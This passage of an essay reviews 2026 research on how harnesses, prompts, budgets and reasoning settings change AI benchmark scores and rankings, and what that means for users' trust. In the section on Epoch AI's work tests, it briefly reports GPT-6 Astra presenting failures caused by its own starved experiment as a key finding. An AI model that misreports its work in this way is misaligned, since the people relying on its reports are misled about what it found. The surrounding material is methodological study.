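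Responsivity is also partly a matter of capability. One item on Lee and colleagues' rating scale is about whether the machine has everything it needs to "fulfill its capabilities". In a survey, people rated a machine significantly higher on responsivity when it was doing a task it was suited for. Chiou and Lee can accept this, because they claim only that responsivity may matter more than reliability when people and machines share work. The hospital experiment fits that claim well, since participants mostly had to decide when to ask for staff and when to give them up. The claim is harder to apply to someone who asks a chatbot a single question and can't easily check the answer.

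### What predictability is measured against

Predictability cannot replace performance as the aim either. A model that got every question wrong would earn a perfect score on Vafa and colleagues' measure if everyone knew it was useless. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues for putting predictability ahead of performance, but it counts performance among the main things people should be able to predict and recommends looking for the best trade-off between the two.

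Its main example shows why an average isn't enough. Six self-driving systems have the same average performance, 62.5%, but one's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, while another's failures follow no simple pattern. Passengers could avoid the roads where the first system does badly, but they would risk a failure on every trip with the second. Another AI system could also make the predictions, so users wouldn't have to work out the pattern themselves.

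Any prediction of a model's success, whoever makes it, is about the model in some configuration. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, people who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it would answer a basic arithmetic question correctly, but it got that question wrong. With a calculator in its harness, the model would probably have got both right, and the same inference would have been justified instead of overtrust.

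The best reply is that useful predictions don't require fixed scores. Suppose a new harness raises the newer model in the lawyer's example to 98% on notice periods and tax and 65% on deposits. Every score has changed, but a lawyer who has learned to handle deposit questions without the model can keep doing so. If the harness instead made the model reliable on deposits and unreliable on tax, that rule would become harmful. Vafa and colleagues scored each model in only one setup, so their results don't show how often a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives a change of harness.

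## How far scores move with prompts, harnesses and budgets

Whether capability belongs to the model alone or to the model and harness together matters in practice only if scores move a lot. If a new harness shifted a model's score by only a point or two, almost any published figure could serve as the reference score. The lawyer's two setups were 30 points apart, enough to turn undertrust into overtrust. In 2026 several teams measured the shift by running the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses. Their results range from almost nothing to nearly 40 points.

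### Large gaps

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, many of which require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The study used 139 questions from the two easier of GAIA's three levels and planned three attempts at each. The simplest harness, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. A second splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the plan-first harness, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out.

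On the harder level, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in ReAct and 84% in the planner-actor-rater harness. ReAct had a web browser instead of the other two harnesses' web search, and it had no text editor, so the 28-point gap mixes the effect of the loop with that of the tools. Opus's scores were close between the two harnesses with the same tools. The gap also excludes attempts that hit a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, and counting those as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points. Only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. Every model also had its reasoning switched off, so the results may not apply to these models in normal use.

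Models sometimes scored differently in harnesses with equal tools, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 75.2% of the harder questions correctly in the planner-actor-rater harness and 86.0% in the plan-first one. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test, scored 22.6% on the easier questions in the plan-first harness, well below its scores in the other two.

An even larger gap appeared on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, a harness that the benchmark's own team had built, and 78% in Claude Code. Yet the older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points *better* in CORE-Agent. The team didn't know why. Perhaps Anthropic had tuned the newer models to Claude Code, or perhaps CORE-Agent's detailed instructions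 helped weaker models and got in the way of stronger ones. (Correcting mistakes in the grading then raised the 78% to 95%, with no change to the model or the harness.)

### Small gaps

Scores mostly move much less on programming tests with well-developed harnesses. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared Claude Code with two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the second of which gives the model only a command line. They ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public code projects, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed the outcome of 26%.

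A small test can easily miss a real difference between two harnesses, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that they perform alike. Liu and Han therefore checked whether the whole 90% interval for a difference lay within a margin, such as 5 points either way. On a larger set of up to 445 tasks with four of the models, 8 of the 12 differences met this criterion. The difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent met it with all four models and averaged 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

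The exceptions all involved OpenCode. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, it trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks (90% interval: 7 to 23), but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results on a corrected edition of SWE-bench Pro. Three downloadable models were each run in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 95% of the tasks or more in every harness, so a better harness could add little. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45, depending on the harness. Inkling solved 21 in one harness and 32 in another, a gap of 22 percentage points.

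METR measures a model's time horizon, roughly the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Critics suspected that METR was underestimating models by running them in its own simple harnesses. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these harnesses with the developers' products. When the results were resampled, Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct harness 50.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in the METR harness it was compared with only 14.5% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant.

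Moving Claude Opus 4.5 into Claude Code made no detectable difference on METR's tasks, added 9.5 points in the earlier SWE-bench Pro comparison, and added 36 points on CORE-Bench. The tasks and the harness Claude Code was compared with were different each time, and no single number describes how much Claude Code adds to this model's scores.

Harnesses with similar scores can also differ greatly in how many tokens they use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each. With the same model, the success rates of any two harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points, and the interval for the largest difference ran from 0 to 18. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness. Some of that ratio may come from how the harnesses count tokens. Still, a user with a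 fixed budget could get far fewer tasks done with OpenCode than with Goose.

### Opposite effects inside an average

A harness can affect particular tasks even when its average effect is near zero. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) gave 80 private programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each in its developer's own harness and in a neutral one called deepagents. Opus scored 1.25 points lower in its developer's harness than in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher. The interval for the Opus difference runs from −10.0 to 7.5 points, so the test doesn't show that the two harnesses are equivalent.

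When Arjmandi separated the Opus results by type of task, Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks from real code projects and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. The two effects nearly cancel:

$$\frac{61}{80}(-9.0)+\frac{19}{80}(23.7)\approx-1.25.$$

With a different mix of tasks, the average would have favored Anthropic's harness. Trust matched to the average would be too high for one kind of task and too low for the other. However, Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and 19 tasks is a small sample. The interval for the contest problems runs from 2.6 to 44.7 points.

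It is unclear how common such patterns are. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between harnesses than between models. But Liu and Han looked for tasks that one harness reliably won and found no sign of them. On 12 tasks, a pair of harnesses got different results with both Qwen models, but the same harness won both times on only 5 of them.

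*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covers the most combinations of harnesses and models, with seven harnesses and ten models on 274 office and programming tasks. Average scores differed between the best and worst harness by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models, and by 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. The table gives this difference for each model.

| Comparison | Harnesses | Models | Tasks | Largest gap for each model |
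|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | 3 | 5 | 139 | 3 to 28 points, depending on model and level |
| Yao and colleagues | 7 | 10 | 274 | 5.0 to 9.5 points, and 39.2 for one model |
| Liu and Han, larger set | 3 | 4 | up to 445 | 1.8 to 9.2 points |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 642 | 0.9 to 7.5 points |
| Vats and Golev | 3 | 2 | 50 | 2 to 8 points |
| Arjmandi | 2 | 2 | 80 | 1.25 points |

Comparisons with more harnesses tend to show larger gaps between the highest and lowest average scores, partly because of noise. Even if all the harnesses are equally good, noise alone produces a gap, which tends to grow as more harnesses are compared.

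The choice of harness also matters. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed a public leaderboard and found that, after accounting for price and benchmark, the harness explained more of the variation in performance than the model did. But in Dan and colleagues' experiment, the model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded and the harness 0.3%. The leaderboard isn't a controlled experiment, and it compares harnesses built for one benchmark with a general one in which the model must write Python code for every action. Dan and colleagues compared three harnesses, all suited to the task.

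### What a harness leaves out

That contrast may explain why the results conflict. Gaps between harnesses may be large when one lacks something the task needs, such as memory or a way to submit the answer, and small when both have it.

In the clearest example, *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) connected a general-purpose harness, OpenClaw, to a programming benchmark in two ways. The model GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks with a minimal connection and 71.2% with a full one. The minimal setup scored lower mainly because 69.1% of its code changes were in a form that the grader couldn't apply. METR would presumably class most of those failures as spurious.

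Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, changing one part of a harness at a time. One part was context management, which trims or summarizes the record of a task so that it fits in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Without it, a run ended as soon as the record outgrew the window. Context management had the following effect, averaged over four models on SWE-bench Verified:

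| Context window (tokens) | Points gained from context management |
|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35.7 |
| 64,000 | 15.9 |
| 96,000 | 5.5 |
| 128,000 | 2.7 |

Without context management, 78.7% of runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% overflowed the largest. The gain from context management shrank as fewer runs overflowed, which is what we would expect if the explanation is correct.

Liu and Han's results partly fit too. Qwen3.8-27B did worse in OpenCode mainly, it seems, because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, doesn't ask a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. This ended 34 runs, 33 of which failed. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though the improvement wasn't statistically significant. Removing something the model can replace should do little harm, and Claude Opus 5 solved about as many of the 45 hardest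 tasks in Claude Code without the file-editing tools, or without the command line, as it did with everything available.

Other results don't fit so easily. Fan and colleagues also replaced their harness's file and search tools with a command line. Nemotron-3 550B, the largest model they tested, gained 3.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, but Mistral Medium 3.5 lost 23.2. About a third of Mistral's runs ended without editing any files, compared with 1.2% when it had the full set of tools. The command line was sufficient for the task, but Mistral used it badly for that kind of work. On a different set of tasks, though, Mistral scored 6.7 points higher with only the command line.

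The explanation is more plausible if it means that a harness must supply what *this model* needs for *this task*, but it then risks becoming circular. If the only evidence that Mistral needed the file tools is that it did worse without them, the explanation fits any result. It also doesn't identify what Gemini lacked in Starace's planner-actor-rater harness, or what Opus 4.8 lacked on Arjmandi's contest problems.

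A rival explanation is that models do better in harnesses they were trained on. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on the records of one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. Fan and colleagues similarly found that Nemotron-3 30B, when given only a command line, kept calling tools it had presumably learned about in training. On one benchmark, 66% of its runs ended after such calls. If this explanation is right, scores could still differ between two harnesses that both supply everything a task requires.

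### Prompts

Now that models are built to reason step by step, missing information in a prompt can matter more than its wording. In one task from SWE-Bench Pro, the agent had to write code that lists the applications installed on a Mac. A hidden test expected one of them to appear as "Sample", but the instructions didn't say to drop ".app", so agents reasonably returned "Sample.app", and every configuration failed. After Dan and colleagues' engineers added this requirement to the instructions, all five systems they tested passed. Of 27 repaired instructions, 18 belonged to tasks that every configuration had failed, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

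The old failures were not evidence that the models couldn't write the code. But users leave out requirements too, as the medical trial and ChatBench showed, and get the same kind of failure. Pashby's list of permitted answers also worked by telling the model what form of answer would count.

The amount of standing instruction seems to matter much less. At every step, Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Their average scores in Liu and Han's larger test were practically the same. The two harnesses also have different tools, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, and rewording may still have some effect. Liu and Han cite a study by Mahmud and colleagues in which some models handled tasks reworded without a change in meaning better than others did, and the best model depended on the harness.

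### Budgets and reasoning

More computing power helps only if a run would otherwise have stopped too soon. METR worried that it had given Claude Opus 4.5 too few tokens in Claude Code, so it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million. In a preliminary measurement, the time horizon barely changed. Dan and colleagues found that the typical failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as much as the typical successful one, so many failures came from agents that kept working without getting anywhere. (Harder tasks probably cause both the extra length and the failure.)

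When a limit does cut runs short, its effect depends on the harness. Arjmandi limited every run to 20 minutes. With Claude Opus 4.8, this ended 32 of 160 runs in deepagents, 11 of which had already produced a correct solution, and only one in Anthropic's harness. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, Nemotron-3 550B without context management solved 6.4% of tasks with the smallest context window and 59.8% with the largest, a gain of 53 points. With the fullest version of context management, the same change in the window raised its score by only 10 points, from 55.6% to 65.8%.

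The effect of reasoning also depends on the harness. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two harnesses. Each of the 45 tasks is worth 2.2 points, so only the 11-point drop is large enough to take seriously. On ARC-AGI-3, reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard harness and almost none with the provider adapter.

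Evaluators' own budgets limit how much they can do to elicit a model's best performance. Starace notes that in its original time-horizon study, METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning harnesses for two models and did less for the rest. Starace also notes that METR treats its figures as reasonable lower bounds. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation. A small measured gap between configurations may therefore mean only that nobody outside the model's developer has found a much better one.

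### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

Starace predicted that better models would depend less on their harness, but the results supported this only on the easier questions. With faulty attempts excluded, the gaps on those questions shrank from 25 points for Claude Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the most capable of the three. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus.

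Yao and colleagues found a clearer trend. Among their ten models, those with higher average scores tended to vary less between harnesses (the rank correlation was −0.76, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Zheng and colleagues' results are consistent with this: GLM 5.1 scored 10 points higher in a harness called Hermes Agent than in one called GenericAgent, while the weaker Qwen 3.6-flash scored 24 points higher.

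But average scores in *Harness-Bench* include partial credit, and someone who needs a finished report needs to know how often a model completes the whole task. By that measure, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest average score, still varied by 9.1 points between harnesses, and GLM-5.3 varied by 13.5. The GLM-5.3 result is more convincing, because with one run per task, seven equally good harnesses could easily differ by 7 or 8 points by chance.

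Fan and colleagues' experiment suggests why the evidence is mixed. A harness can help a model do things it does badly, and stronger models need less of that help. Keeping an explicit plan added 11.6 points for Nemotron-3 30B on SWE-bench Verified and cost the 550B version 2.0. However, a harness can also stop a model from finishing, and then the stronger model has more to lose. Suppose a limit ends a share *f* of runs that would otherwise have had the model's usual success rate *p*. The loss is

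$$\text{loss}=f\,p.$$

If a limit ends half of all runs, a model that would have solved 80% of the tasks loses 40 points, and a model that would have solved 20% loses 10. Real limits can lower strong models' scores even more if those models take longer to finish. With the smallest context window, scores without context management were about 12 points lower for Nemotron-3 30B and about 48 points lower for the 550B version.

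The elicitation gap may therefore shrink or grow as models improve, depending on what the poorer harness lacks. If a company upgrades the model in its product but keeps a restrictive harness, the published score could rise more than the performance its customers get. Customers who raised their expectations to match the score would then overtrust the product.

### An experiment that could settle the matter

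To test whether missing parts explain the large gaps, researchers would have to say what is missing before they see any scores. They could list what each harness in several pairs lacks, such as a way to continue a cut-off response or a record of earlier steps. They would then predict which tasks and models should score lower as a result, run the tests, and add only the missing part to the harness that lacks it. This would avoid the circularity in the Mistral case because each prediction could turn out to be wrong.

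If a missing part explains the gap between harnesses, adding it should close most of the gap, and pairs with nothing missing should stay within a margin set in advance, perhaps 3 points. If a gap remains after both harnesses supply the same things, familiarity would explain it better. Researchers could test this by training a copy of one downloadable model in each harness, then swapping the copies. If each copy did best in the harness it was trained in, neither harness would be better in general.

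The test would have to be larger than most of those so far. Liu and Han calculate that a single run on 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time, while a run on 45 tasks detects a 13-point difference only about half the time. Detecting a difference of about 2.5 points as reliably as the 445-task run detects 5 would take roughly four times as many tasks, or about 1,800. The test should also use tasks hard enough that the best models still fail many of them, and include models of several sizes from one family, with their reasoning switched on.

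## Whether rankings and underlying scores survive a change of harness

Models' scores could change with every harness while their order stayed the same. This would happen if each new harness raised or lowered every model's score by about the same amount, and the differences between scores would then reflect the models rather than the harness. Exam marks often work this way. A strict examiner marks everyone down, but the better students still tend to come out ahead, and an average over several examiners and many questions is a fair measure of each student's ability. Psychologists developed generalizability theory to calculate how reliable such an average is. Hardy, Azam and colleagues applied it to AI agents in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026).

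### Universe scores and reliability

A tester must first specify which tasks and harnesses a claim about a model covers. The theory calls this set the universe, and the model's average over it the universe score. Harding and Sharadin's definition uses the best result over a set of configurations, whereas the universe score describes how a model usually does. Both are fixed only once the set is chosen. Suppose the lawyer's universe gives equal weight to the chat window, where the model scores 60%, and the harness that searches the file, where it scores 90%. The universe score is 75%, which is what the lawyer expected, but it is 15 points off in either setup.

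Nobody can run a whole universe, so a test samples some tasks and harnesses. To work out how good the sample is, Hardy and colleagues split the results into parts, much like the earlier four-part formula for models and harnesses but with tasks added. With *p* as the probability that model *m* in harness *h* solves task *t*,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\tau_t+\gamma_{mh}+\gamma_{mt}+\gamma_{ht}.$$

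As before, $\alpha_m$, $\beta_h$ and $\gamma_{mh}$ stand for the model, the harness and their fit. The new terms are $\tau_t$, for how easy the task is, and two $\gamma$ terms, one for how well the task suits the model and one for how well it suits the harness. Each term has a variance, such as $\sigma_M^2$ for $\alpha_m$, which measures how much the term varies across models, harnesses or tasks.

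Reliability is the variance between models divided by that variance plus error. If every model attempts $n_t$ tasks in each of $n_h$ harnesses, then

$$R_M=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_t}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MH}^2}{n_h}+\dfrac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n_t n_h}}.$$

The last term is leftover noise, with a variance of about 3.29 on this scale. At a reliability of 1, the test would rank the models in the same order as their universe scores. The general effects of harnesses and tasks don't appear, because a harness that helps every model equally can't change their order.

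Suppose the variance is 1 for models, 0.5 for combinations of model and harness, and 1 for combinations of model and task. (These numbers are invented.) If an average model solves a task half the time, a model one standard deviation better would solve it 73% of the time. A harness that suits a model one standard deviation better than usual would raise its chance from 50% to 67%. With 100 tasks and one harness,

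$$R_M=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{100}+\frac{0.5}{1}+\frac{3.29}{100}}\approx 0.65.$$

If the scores follow a bell curve, such a test puts two randomly chosen models in the right order about 80% of the time. Other designs give the following reliabilities:

| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.66 |
| unlimited | 1 | unlimited | 0.67 |
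| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.87 |

Nearly all the error in the one-harness tests comes from the 0.5, which only more harnesses can reduce. A tester limited to 100 runs per model does much better running 25 tasks in each of four harnesses than 100 tasks in one. Even unlimited tasks in a single harness would only show precisely how well each model does in that harness, without telling the tester anything about how it does in others.

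The same one-harness test is excellent for ranking model-harness pairs. For someone choosing between pairs, the quality of the harness and its fit with the model are real differences between the candidates, so they move from the error to the signal. If the variance is 0.5 for harnesses and 1 for combinations of harness and task, the reliability for pairs is

$$R_{\text{pair}}=\frac{1+0.5+0.5}{1+0.5+0.5+\frac{1+1+3.29}{100}}\approx 0.97.$$

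But to calibrate trust, a user needs to know how often a model succeeds as well as how it ranks. A harness that lowers every model's score by 20 points leaves the rankings unchanged but matters a great deal for calibration. Counting the general effect of harnesses as error lowers the reliability for models in this example from 0.65 to about 0.49, before accounting for differences in task difficulty. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that real benchmarks were substantially less reliable for scores than for rankings.

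### What the leaderboard data show

The main data are nearly 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which a Princeton group maintains. The runs cover 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. Depending on the benchmark, reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed model-harness pairs and from 0.15 to 0.84 for models alone. At 0.15, a test would order two random models correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

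Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.10 on any of the benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

They also estimated how similarly the same models rank on the same tasks in two different harnesses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimates ran from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The 95% intervals are wide, from 0.004 to 0.58 for the lowest estimate and from 0.63 to 0.95 for the highest. There can be large exceptions even when overall agreement is good. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code, while Opus 4.1 did worse.

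These estimates rest on only two or three harnesses per benchmark, typically a general-purpose one and one built for that benchmark. Two general-purpose harnesses might agree more. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, 13 models made up 14 model-harness pairs, so only one model ran in both harnesses. That is too little data to learn much about how harnesses affect the ranking, whatever the statistical method.

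Reliability can also be low because the models being compared are similar. If the models in the worked example were half as spread out, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, reliability with the same 100 tasks and single harness would fall from 0.65 to 0.32. A leaderboard of closely matched frontier models will therefore look unreliable even if it would easily separate those models from much weaker ones.

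The best evidence for a stable component comes from combining the benchmarks. Spreading a fixed number of tasks across all nine raises the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues also used the combined data to estimate each model's general ability, then compared the resulting order with the order on each of four benchmarks they had left out. The orders agreed on roughly 89% of pairs of models, compared with 73% when models were ranked by a plain average of their scores. Three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and many neighboring models remained too close to separate. Still, the estimate from one set of benchmarks predicted the order on others, which suggests that changing the harness and benchmark does not completely reorder the models.

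### Where the order reverses and where it holds

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in each of four harnesses on three benchmarks. The most striking reversal was on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Harness | Tasks solved by Claude Opus 5 | Tasks solved by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
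| PI | 19 | 38 |

Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands could be luck, since the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 9 points if one treats them as independent. GPT's 30-point lead in PI is much too large to be luck, and so is the 38-point change in the gap between the models from one harness to the other. The size of GPT's advantage clearly depends on the harness, but it is less certain that Claude is ever really ahead.

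This may be partly because PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so a command that never finishes can block a run permanently. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on most of its commands. If capability means a model's best result in any of these harnesses, the two models are nearly equal, at 36 and 38 tasks.

Other parts of the order were stable. Kimi K3 came fourth and DeepSeek V4 Pro fifth in all four harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4. GPT-6 Astra came first in 10 of the 12 combinations of harness and benchmark, and both exceptions were in OpenHands. Five models make ten pairs, and the published scores show how many of those pairs kept the same order in every harness:

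| Benchmark | Gap between best and worst model (average over harnesses) | Pairs in the same order in all four harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 47 points | 8 of 10 |
| ALE-CLI (professional work) | 9 points | 5 of 10 |
| TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | 7 points | 4 of 10 |

If the models were all equally good, chance would preserve the order of about one pair in eight. As the reliability formula implies, the models' fit with a harness rarely changes their order when they differ a lot, but often does when they are close.

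The ranking of harnesses isn't fixed either. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four general-purpose harnesses across several models and six benchmarks. OpenCode did best overall, but the best harness changed with the model and the benchmark. They also scored each model in each harness as a share of its performance in its best harness. DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview had the highest average share, so it lost the least when run in a less suitable harness.

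*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of a ranking that survives a change of harness. In its tests on 36 long research and engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code ranked in the same order in Claude Code, in their own developers' harnesses and in OpenCode. Opus had only two distinct settings, since Claude Code is its developer's harness. In Claude Code, Opus averaged 0.739 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663. Moving GPT-5.5 to another harness raised its average by at most 0.019, far too little to close the gap. Kimi gained up to 0.055, mainly because its results became more consistent from run to run.

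Small tests can suggest that rankings survive a change of harness or that they don't. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four harnesses on 15 customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first or tied for first in every harness, while the order of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o changed between harnesses. But when Sonnet was rerun in one harness with nothing changed, its score went from 73% to 87%, a larger difference than most of the gaps between models.

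Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, seems to offer broader support for stable rankings. Ndzomga asked whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks can predict how agents do on the whole benchmark, including agents in a harness that played no part in choosing the tasks. The predicted order was close to the real one, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the predicted scores explained only 65% of the variation in the real scores. (Both figures use whichever way of choosing tasks worked best on each benchmark, so they are somewhat flattering.)

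However, the agents that Ndzomga ranks are model-harness pairs. The result shows that a fraction of the tasks is enough to rank these pairs. This fits the high reliability that Hardy and colleagues found for pairs, partly because seven of Ndzomga's eight benchmarks come from the same leaderboard. The result doesn't show whether models keep their order in a different harness.

The difference between predicting ranks and predicting scores matters for trust. A stable ranking helps with what Lee and See call resolution, because users can learn to trust the better system more. But they can still overtrust both systems by 20 points.

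### A general index and real work

An index that combines many benchmarks should be steadier than any one of them, for the same reason that pooling raised reliability. Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index with the method of its *Rosetta Stone* paper. In outline, it treats the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $s_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The formula has no term for the harness, so if most of a model's published scores come from a harness that suits it, the index counts the benefit as capability.

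In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, the order reverses, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and GPT-6 Astra at 164. Both differences are small. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's older o3 model at 147, with a 90% interval from 145 to 149. The best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year, so two points equals about seven weeks of progress.

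Epoch AI has also tested whether models can do its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round. Graders held each model's output to the same requirements as an employee's, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, as one might expect from two models so close on the index.

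A score of 65% on a task is still a failure, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

The next versions of the two models were again roughly level on the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. Someone who trusted the two leading models equally because of the index would have misjudged at least one of them for this kind of work.

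Only the October result fits the index, and two comparisons on one employer's tasks can't establish whether it or the November result is typical. Models also rank differently on other professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but found it weak at software engineering. Even a precise single score can't show which jobs a model does better or worse.

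Users would also have trouble using an index value to predict how well a model will do on their own tasks. To convert 166 into a chance of success, the lawyer would need to know how difficult lease questions are on the same scale, but the index only gives difficulties for benchmarks.

### Perplexity

All these scores depend on elicitation to some extent. Perplexity mostly avoids it. Before developers train a language model to follow instructions or solve problems, they pretrain it to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, and perplexity puts the loss on another scale:

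$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L},$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the tokens of the text. If a model gives every correct next token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. The tester feeds in the text and reads off the probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on a harness, a set of tools, a level of reasoning effort or a grader. It still depends on which text the tester chooses. The measure is close in spirit to Hu and Frank's suggestion that a language model's competence lies in its probabilities.

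In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post proposing perplexity as a common measure for comparing different developers' models (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they understand their models better, so he was not offering users a guide to trust. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the weaknesses he named: perplexity is hard to compare across companies, is remote from any practical test, misses advances made outside pretraining, and has an unknown lower limit.

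Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 scores only 137 despite having a lower loss than o3, so a user judging by perplexity would expect GPT-4.5 to be the better model.

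Kaplan also objects that a developer could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text a little worse but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior.

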